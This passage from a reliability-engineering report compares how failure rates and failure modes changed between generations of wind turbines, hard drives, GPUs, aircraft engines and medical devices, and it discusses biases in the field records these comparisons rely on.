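A strict test can't show how software will handle a failure mode that no earlier design had. The bearing software gives a separate score for each known type of fault, such as damage to the inner ring, the outer ring or the balls. It has no score for a type that was missing from its training data, so a new kind of crack will appear as a known fault or as no fault. Operators can reduce this risk by also flagging any unit whose readings look unlike anything in the training data, but this causes more false alarms in the early months, when all readings from a new design look unusual.

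## How failure behaviour has changed between successive generations

Every method of forecasting failures from earlier equipment assumes that successive generations fail in similar ways. Two generations can be alike in their overall failure rate, in how that rate changes with age, or in their main failure modes, without being alike in all three. Field records of wind turbines, disk drives and computer processors give some idea of how often generations are alike, but the evidence is imperfect because the records seldom cover two generations at the same ages, in the same surroundings and with the same definition of a failure.

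### Wind turbines on land and at sea

*Reliability and O&M key performance indicators of onshore and offshore wind turbines* (Walgern, Stratmann and colleagues, 2026) analyses maintenance reports from 1,089 turbines of up to 9 megawatts in seven European countries. The reports date from 2006 to 2024 and cover more than 4,200 operating years. The paper counts a failure only when technicians had to replace a component, so it excludes work such as tightening a bolt or topping up oil.

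Offshore turbines averaged 4.3 failures a year each, and onshore turbines 3.3. Per megawatt of capacity, however, offshore turbines failed less often, at 1.09 times a year compared with 1.73 onshore. Together, these rates imply an average capacity of about 4 megawatts offshore and 1.9 onshore. The offshore turbines were about twice as large and failed only 30 percent more often, though they also came from different makers and worked in different weather.

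Whether failures are counted per turbine or per megawatt matters a great deal to a buyer whose next turbines will be larger. Suppose the old turbines are rated at 4 megawatts and each fails 4.3 times a year, and the new ones will be rated at 10 megawatts. Each new turbine will also fail 4.3 times a year if the rate per turbine stays the same, but 10.75 times if the rate per megawatt does.

The truth is probably in between, because only some parts fail more often as turbines grow. In a more detailed analysis, Walgern and colleagues found no clear trend with rated power for the control system, the yaw system (which turns the turbine into the wind), the lifting gear and the weather instruments. They did find a trend for the rotor, the pitch system (which turns the blades), the hydraulics, the generator, its switchgear and the converter, which adapts the generator's output to the grid. Offshore,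 the four subsystems without a trend account for 0.36 failures per megawatt a year, or about 1.4 on a 4-megawatt turbine. If these stay at 1.4 and all other failures grow in proportion to power, a 10-megawatt turbine will fail about 8.7 times a year. That is still likely to be too high, since the other failures may grow less than in proportion to power.

The ranking of turbine parts by failure rate was fairly similar on land and at sea. In both settings, the rotor and pitch system failed most often, the control system came second, and the converter was fourth. The lifting gear was an exception, failing 0.025 times per megawatt a year on land and 0.126 times at sea, where it ranked third. An analyst who scaled every part's onshore failure rate by 0.63, the ratio for the whole turbine, would have forecast 0.015 for the lifting gear, about an eighth of the actual rate.

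Failure rates differed about as much between makers as between sites. One offshore manufacturer's turbines failed 1.6 to 2.4 times as often per megawatt as those of the other three, and the onshore makers' rates ranged from 1.5 to 2.5 failures per megawatt. A forecast based on a mixed fleet's average could therefore be off by a factor of two for a buyer who changes supplier.

Walgern and colleagues tracked failures by age within one turbine type at a time, so that design changes would not be mistaken for ageing. In the type they show, failures were frequent at first, fell to a low level in years 5 to 8 and rose again from year 9, which is a bathtub curve with an unusually short flat stretch. They saw the same general trend in other types, both onshore and offshore. The drive train, yaw system and converter followed this trend, but failures of the hydraulics and generator rose steadily with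 age. An owner who budgeted from the rate in years 5 to 8 would set aside too little for most of a turbine's life.

### An older offshore fleet

The best comparison is with a fleet that researchers at the University of Strathclyde studied a decade earlier. *Failure Rate, Repair Time and Unscheduled O&M Cost Analysis* (Carroll, McDonald and McMillan, 2015) covers about 350 offshore turbines over 1,768 turbine-years, all of one type and rated at 2 to 4 megawatts. Each turbine failed 8.3 times a year on average, nearly twice the 4.3 that Walgern and colleagues found offshore.

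The lower failure rate in Walgern and colleagues' study does not show that turbines have become twice as reliable, because the two studies define failure differently. Carroll and colleagues counted every unscheduled visit on which technicians used any material, even carbon brushes or oil. Their figure works out at 2.1 to 4.2 failures per megawatt, depending on the turbines' exact size, which they could not disclose. Walgern and colleagues report 1.09 failures per megawatt, plus 1.65 corrective visits that used no spare parts, for a total of 2.74. The difference in definition could therefore explain the whole gap if Carroll's turbines had a capacity of about 3 megawatts or more, and over half of it if they were smaller.

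The two fleets aged differently. The Strathclyde turbines averaged 10.8 failures each in their first year, 7.4 in the fifth, 13.3 in the sixth and 7.9 in the eighth. The jump in year six came from the pitch and hydraulic systems. Only 32 percent of the turbines were more than five years old, so a few wind farms may have caused it. Still, an owner who had used these data to plan for the newer fleet would have expected the most failures in year six, in the middle of the period when that fleet had the fewest.

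Pitch systems were among the most frequent sources of failure in both data sets. Converters accounted for about 2 percent of failures in the Strathclyde fleet but 11 percent of offshore failures in the newer data set. Some of the increase could come from differences in classification, because Carroll and colleagues listed other electrical components separately. Design probably contributed too. The older turbines all had induction generators, which usually need a converter for only part of their output, while nearly half the turbines in the newer data set had converters that handle all of it.

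Reported rates of large replacements can depend heavily on what counts as a replacement. Carroll and colleagues put generator replacements at 0.095 per turbine a year, counting any repair that used more than €10,000 of materials. Walgern and colleagues found 0.021 major generator replacements per megawatt, or about 0.08 for a 4-megawatt turbine. The two rates are similar, but nearly all the replacements Walgern and colleagues counted were of generator bearings. Replacements of the whole generator, which need a ship that can jack itself up above the waves, occurred at a rate of only 0.0012 per megawatt.

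If the newer rates are scaled in proportion to power, a 15-megawatt turbine would have about 0.018 generator, 0.009 rotor and 0.15 drive-train replacements a year by such ships. On that basis, the experts whom Jenkins interviewed were about right on generators and rotors. Their forecast for gearbox replacements (0.022 to 0.063 a year) was far lower than the drive-train figure, but that figure also includes main bearings and shafts.

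### Successive disk drives from one maker

Backblaze's drives allow a cleaner comparison, because one company runs them all and applies one definition of failure. The table covers three makers and shows, for each capacity, the model with the most drives in service. Each maker's larger drives are also its younger ones, so each row can be treated as the predecessor of the row below. Rates are failures per 100 drive-years. The lifetime rates, up to March 2026, come from Backblaze (2026), where the headings of the lifetime and quarterly tables are swapped. The ages and the rates for April to June come from *Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026).

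| Drive | Average age, months | Lifetime rate | Multiple of predecessor | April–June 2026 rate | Multiple of predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate 8 TB | 105 | 1.94 | – | 3.44 | – |
| Seagate 10 TB | 102 | 3.13 | 1.6 | 9.33 | 2.7 |
| Seagate 12 TB | 74 | 2.09 | 0.67 | 3.17 | 0.34 |
| Seagate 14 TB | 63 | 1.38 | 0.66 | 1.50 | 0.47 |
| Seagate 16 TB | 44 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Seagate 24 TB | 12 | 2.89 | 4.3 | 3.30 | 5.1 |
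| Toshiba 14 TB | 67 | 1.03 | – | 1.94 | – |
| Toshiba 16 TB | 34 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.52 |
| Toshiba 20 TB | 12 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Toshiba 24 TB | 6 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Western Digital 14 TB | 64 | 0.52 | – | 1.07 | – |
| Western Digital 16 TB | 37 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Western Digital 22 TB | 19 | 0.58 | 1.14 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Western Digital 26 TB | 3 | 0.67 | 1.16 | 0.95 | 1.7 |

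The predecessor's lifetime failure rate was within a factor of two of the successor's in 9 of 11 cases. For the April to June rates, this was true in only 5 of 11 cases, and in none of the five Seagate cases. The lifetime comparison is closer to what a buyer wants to know, because it includes the old drives' early years. The quarterly comparison is between drives up to nine years old and much younger ones, so it mixes the effects of design and age.

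Seagate's 24-terabyte drive has failed much more often than the 16-terabyte model's record would have led a buyer to expect. By March 2026 these drives had run for about 7,600 drive-years. At the 16-terabyte model's rate, Backblaze would have expected 52 failures, but it had 220. The failure rate was 3.29 in the first quarter of 2026 and 3.30 in the second, so it shows no sign yet of the fall that a bathtub curve would predict if early defects were the cause.

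Western Digital's rates, by contrast, barely changed over four generations. The newest generation's rate is still uncertain because the 26-terabyte model had only five failures by March, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.6.

These ratios also give a rough estimate of how much successive generations differ, which the navy had to guess when it discounted its old engine's record. The root mean square of the logarithms of the 11 lifetime ratios is 0.57. With that spread, even an unlimited record of the predecessor is as informative as about 3 failures of the new model ($1/0.57^2$), close to the 4 that the navy chose. Without the jump to 24 terabytes, the spread would be 0.39 and the record would be as informative as 6 to 7 failures. One bad generation in eleven roughly halves the value of the predecessor's record, and a forecaster can't know in advance whether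 the next one will be bad.

The result also depends on which drive counts as the predecessor. Backblaze runs two 14-terabyte Seagate models with lifetime failure rates of 1.38 and 5.78, and three 12-terabyte models from HGST, a brand that Western Digital owned, with rates of 0.62, 1.69 and 2.28. Two models of the same make and size can differ as much as two generations do. Choosing the most numerous model for the table probably favours reliable ones, because a company tends to buy more of the models that work well.

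The HGST drives also show that related models can age differently. Between April and June 2026, one 12-terabyte model with an average age of 84 months had a failure rate of 7.63, up from 3.98 the quarter before. Another, with an average age of 78 months, had a rate of 1.08. An owner who had used the first model's failure curve to forecast the second would have replaced thousands of sound drives.

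Differences between makers seem to last longer than differences between models. A study of 1.66 million drive-years found that Seagate and Toshiba drives failed about twice as often as Western Digital and HGST drives (Tom's Hardware, *Peer-reviewed study of 443,000 Backblaze hard drives ranks HGST most reliable*). Toshiba's 14- and 16-terabyte drives in the table also have about twice the lifetime failure rate of Western Digital's. A new drive's maker may therefore predict its failure rate better than the record of any one earlier model, though Toshiba's 24-terabyte drives do not fit this pattern, at least in their first months.

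### Two generations of processors in one computing centre

Large computing centres buy a new generation of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, every two or three years. A system called Delta ran Nvidia's A100 alongside its successor, the H100. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied 1,056 of these processors over 11.7 million GPU-hours in *Story of Two GPUs*.

The H100's average time between memory errors was 3.2 times shorter than the A100's. Its other critical hardware was much more reliable, and some of the A100's faults were rarer on the H100 or did not appear at all. A centre that had planned for the H100 from the A100's record would have expected too few memory errors and too many other hardware faults. These mistakes would have partly cancelled out in the total number of failures, but the centre would still have had the wrong kinds of spares and software.

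Part of the increase in memory errors comes from the H100's larger memory. The A100 has 40 or 80 gigabytes and the H100 usually 80 or more, so each H100 has more cells that can go wrong. Cui and colleagues also concluded that the H100's memory-error recovery mechanisms were inadequate for the larger capacity. They projected that bigger systems would need about 5 percent more processors than the work requires, to replace those that are unavailable.

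Cui and colleagues had 895 days of records for the A100 and 146 for the H100, so the H100's figures come entirely from its early life, when the bathtub curve puts failure rates high. The figures for both chips also come from one centre, whose cooling and workload may be unusual. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) addresses that problem for the A100's generation by combining data from 10,693 processors in three supercomputers, including Delta, but it covers no H100s.

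Newer evidence on memory is mixed. *RangeGuard* (2026) reports 5,600 failures per billion device-hours for HBM2, the stacked memory used before the H100, and 90 for its successor, HBM3, which would be a more than sixtyfold improvement. However, the two figures come from different fleets. HBM3 also corrects many errors inside the memory chip before they reach the rest of the system, so the logs of the two generations do not count the same events, and part of the fall may come from that difference.

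Interrupted jobs are a more practical measure, because an operator notices them whatever the logs record. In a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s, uncorrectable memory errors stopped the job 72 times, or once every 18 hours. That is about 0.030 interruptions per processor a year. The published rate of 90 per billion hours would imply only 0.0008, or 0.004 if it is for just one of the five memory stacks on each chip.

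*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a later job on about 32,000 GPUs with the same type of memory. Memory caused 22.9 percent of them. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 0.024 memory-caused interruptions per GPU per year, close to the earlier figure.

The memory failure rate hardly changed, but the ranking of causes did. Faults in the processors' computing units had been the leading cause of interruptions. After engineers fixed specific failure modes and isolated misbehaving units, these faults fell to fourth place, with 7.4 percent of interruptions, and memory became the leading cause. The main causes of failure can therefore change within a single generation, and the next buyer will get the wrong ranking from records that end before such repairs.

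### Contaminated metal in the geared turbofan

Sometimes a new generation has a fault that no analysis of the old one's past would have predicted. Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan, an aircraft engine with a gear that lets the fan turn more slowly than the turbine, entered service on the Airbus A320neo in 2016. In July 2023 its parent company, RTX, disclosed that some of the metal powder Pratt & Whitney had made engine discs from between late 2015 and 2021 was contaminated. Tiny impurities in the nickel alloy can start cracks in the fast-spinning discs. RTX expected to take 600 to 700 more engines off aircraft for inspection between 2023 and 2026 than it had planned, leaving an average of 350 aircraft on the ground from 2024 to 2026.

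The gear was the most obviously new part, but it had nothing to do with the problem. An analyst who adjusted the predecessor's record part by part would have assigned most of the uncertainty to the gear and kept almost the same failure rate for the discs.

The predecessor on earlier A320s was the V2500, which Pratt & Whitney built with partners and which had been in service since 1989. Its record up to 2015 could not have revealed the fault, because the contaminated powder did not yet exist. If engines of this type had run for 100,000 unit-years without a disc failure from this cause, the usual upper bound of $3/T$ would have been 0.00003 failures per unit-year, and would have applied only to discs made from the old powder.

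The first warning about powdered-metal parts in the geared turbofan came from an older engine, the V2500. In March 2020 a V2500 turbine disc burst as an A321 was taking off. Investigators traced the failure to an impurity in the powdered metal, and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, later ordered inspections of similar discs in the geared turbofan as well. In December 2022 a compressor part in a geared turbofan failed for a similar reason. In August 2023 the FAA warned in a directive that such parts could fail much earlier than engineers had calculated.

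The fault was therefore tied to when the engines were made rather than to their design. Recently made units of the old engine provided information about the new one that decades of older units did not. An owner who stopped monitoring the old engine once the new one entered service would lose this source of warning. But the warning came four years after the new engine began flying, far too late for the buyer's first forecast.

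### Medical devices cleared by reference to earlier ones

In the United States, manufacturers can get many medical devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway by showing that each is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, its predicate. Many of these devices need no clinical trial. If faults carry over between generations, devices with recalled predicates should be more likely to be recalled themselves.

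In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) studied 156 devices that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They identified predicates, the earlier devices cited to support authorization, for 127 of them, and 56 of the 127 (44 percent) had a predicate with a Class I recall. Recalled devices were 6.4 times as likely to have such a predicate as matched devices without a recall (95 percent confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Of the recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later ones, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall.

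The ratio of 6.4 is easy to misread. It compares how often recalled and unrecalled devices had a bad predicate, whereas a buyer wants to know how much a bad predicate raises the chance of a recall. The figures imply that about 7 percent of the matched devices had a recalled predicate. Since Class I recalls are rare, the ratio that the buyer needs is close to the ratio of the odds:

$$\frac{0.44/0.56}{0.07/0.93} \approx 10$$

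A device with a recalled predicate is therefore much more likely to be recalled than other devices, but a recalled predicate is a poor predictor of whether any single device will be recalled. If 0.5 percent of all cleared devices eventually had a Class I recall, a tenfold difference would mean a risk of about 3 percent for devices with a recalled predicate and 0.3 percent for the others. About 97 in 100 devices with a recalled predicate would then never have a Class I recall.

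The association could also have causes other than an inherited fault. Some devices, such as infusion pumps, are complicated and fail dangerously whoever makes them, and a new pump will usually have another pump as its predicate. Regulators may also look harder at a product whose predecessor caused trouble. A forecaster can use the ratio in any of these cases, since all of them make a recall more likely. An engineer trying to prevent the next recall needs to know which explanation is right, but recall counts don't show whether the successor had the same fault.

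### Why these records are not a random sample

The comparisons above come from equipment that somebody chose to buy, keep and report on. Each choice can make generations look more alike or less alike than they are.

In March 2026, Backblaze had 983 drives left of one 12-terabyte Seagate model. The model's total running time and average age imply that about 39,000 had once been in service, of which 2,297 had failed. The other 35,000 or so left the fleet in working order, and nobody knows how many would have failed had they stayed. Any later failure rate for this model describes only the small fraction of drives that remained.

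Retirement can change the apparent shape of the bathtub curve. Suppose an owner buys equal numbers of two drive models, one that fails at a constant 1 percent a year and one at a constant 5 percent, and retires the worse model after two years. The fleet's failure rate will be about 3 percent in the first two years and 1 percent afterwards. This drop looks like early defects fading, although neither model's failure rate changed. An analyst can avoid misreading the drop by following each model separately, as Walgern and colleagues did with turbine types.

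Old equipment may also disappear from the record just when it begins to show wear. For 2025, Backblaze reported a double-digit failure rate among 1,073 HGST 8-terabyte drives that were about seven and a half years old. All were in the same place in one data centre, so heat or airflow may have contributed as much as age. The model had no failures in the first quarter of 2026. By the second, it had dropped out of the published table, which omits models with few drives, so there will be no data from this group on how such drives fail at ten years.

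Operators also respond to problems they find, which changes the failure rate they later report. Early in 2026 Backblaze found two mechanical problems in some of its drives, one that affected writing and one that appeared when a drive lost and regained power. It restarted the affected systems less often and stopped sending them new data, which kept the failure rate down. An operator running the same drives without these measures would probably have had more failures.

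Some of these drives failed on their first day, but Backblaze's records omit those failures because its program logs a failure only when a drive that was present the day before is missing. The company believes such failures are rare, since drives go through a qualification period first. A forecast for buyers of new equipment should still include them.

The same rule can produce false failures. Backblaze traced a spike in one quarter of 2025 to an upgrade in which staff temporarily removed drives. A comparison of two generations over that quarter would have favoured whichever had fewer drives in the upgrade. The figures for spring 2026 are open to similar doubt. The fleet's overall failure rate rose from 1.24 to 1.73, and 23 of the 31 models in both quarterly tables failed more often than in the quarter before. A rise across so many designs suggests a cause besides design, such as ageing,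 a change in operation or the way the program counts failures.

Wind-turbine data are selected in a different way, because owners and manufacturers decide whether to share them. Carroll and colleagues got their records from one leading manufacturer, and Walgern and colleagues had to hide the makers' names. A company has little reason to share records of an unreliable generation, so published averages may be somewhat too favourable.

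News coverage biases the picture in the opposite direction, because it makes new faults look more common than they are. The geared turbofan's discs are well known because they grounded hundreds of aircraft, while a new engine that fails just like the old one gets little coverage. Suppose 10 of every 100 new generations have a serious new fault, and reporters cover 9 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90. Half of the reported cases will then involve a new fault, five times the true share. To estimate how often new faults appear, an analyst should list every generation change in a field over some period before looking at the outcomes, and then follow them all.
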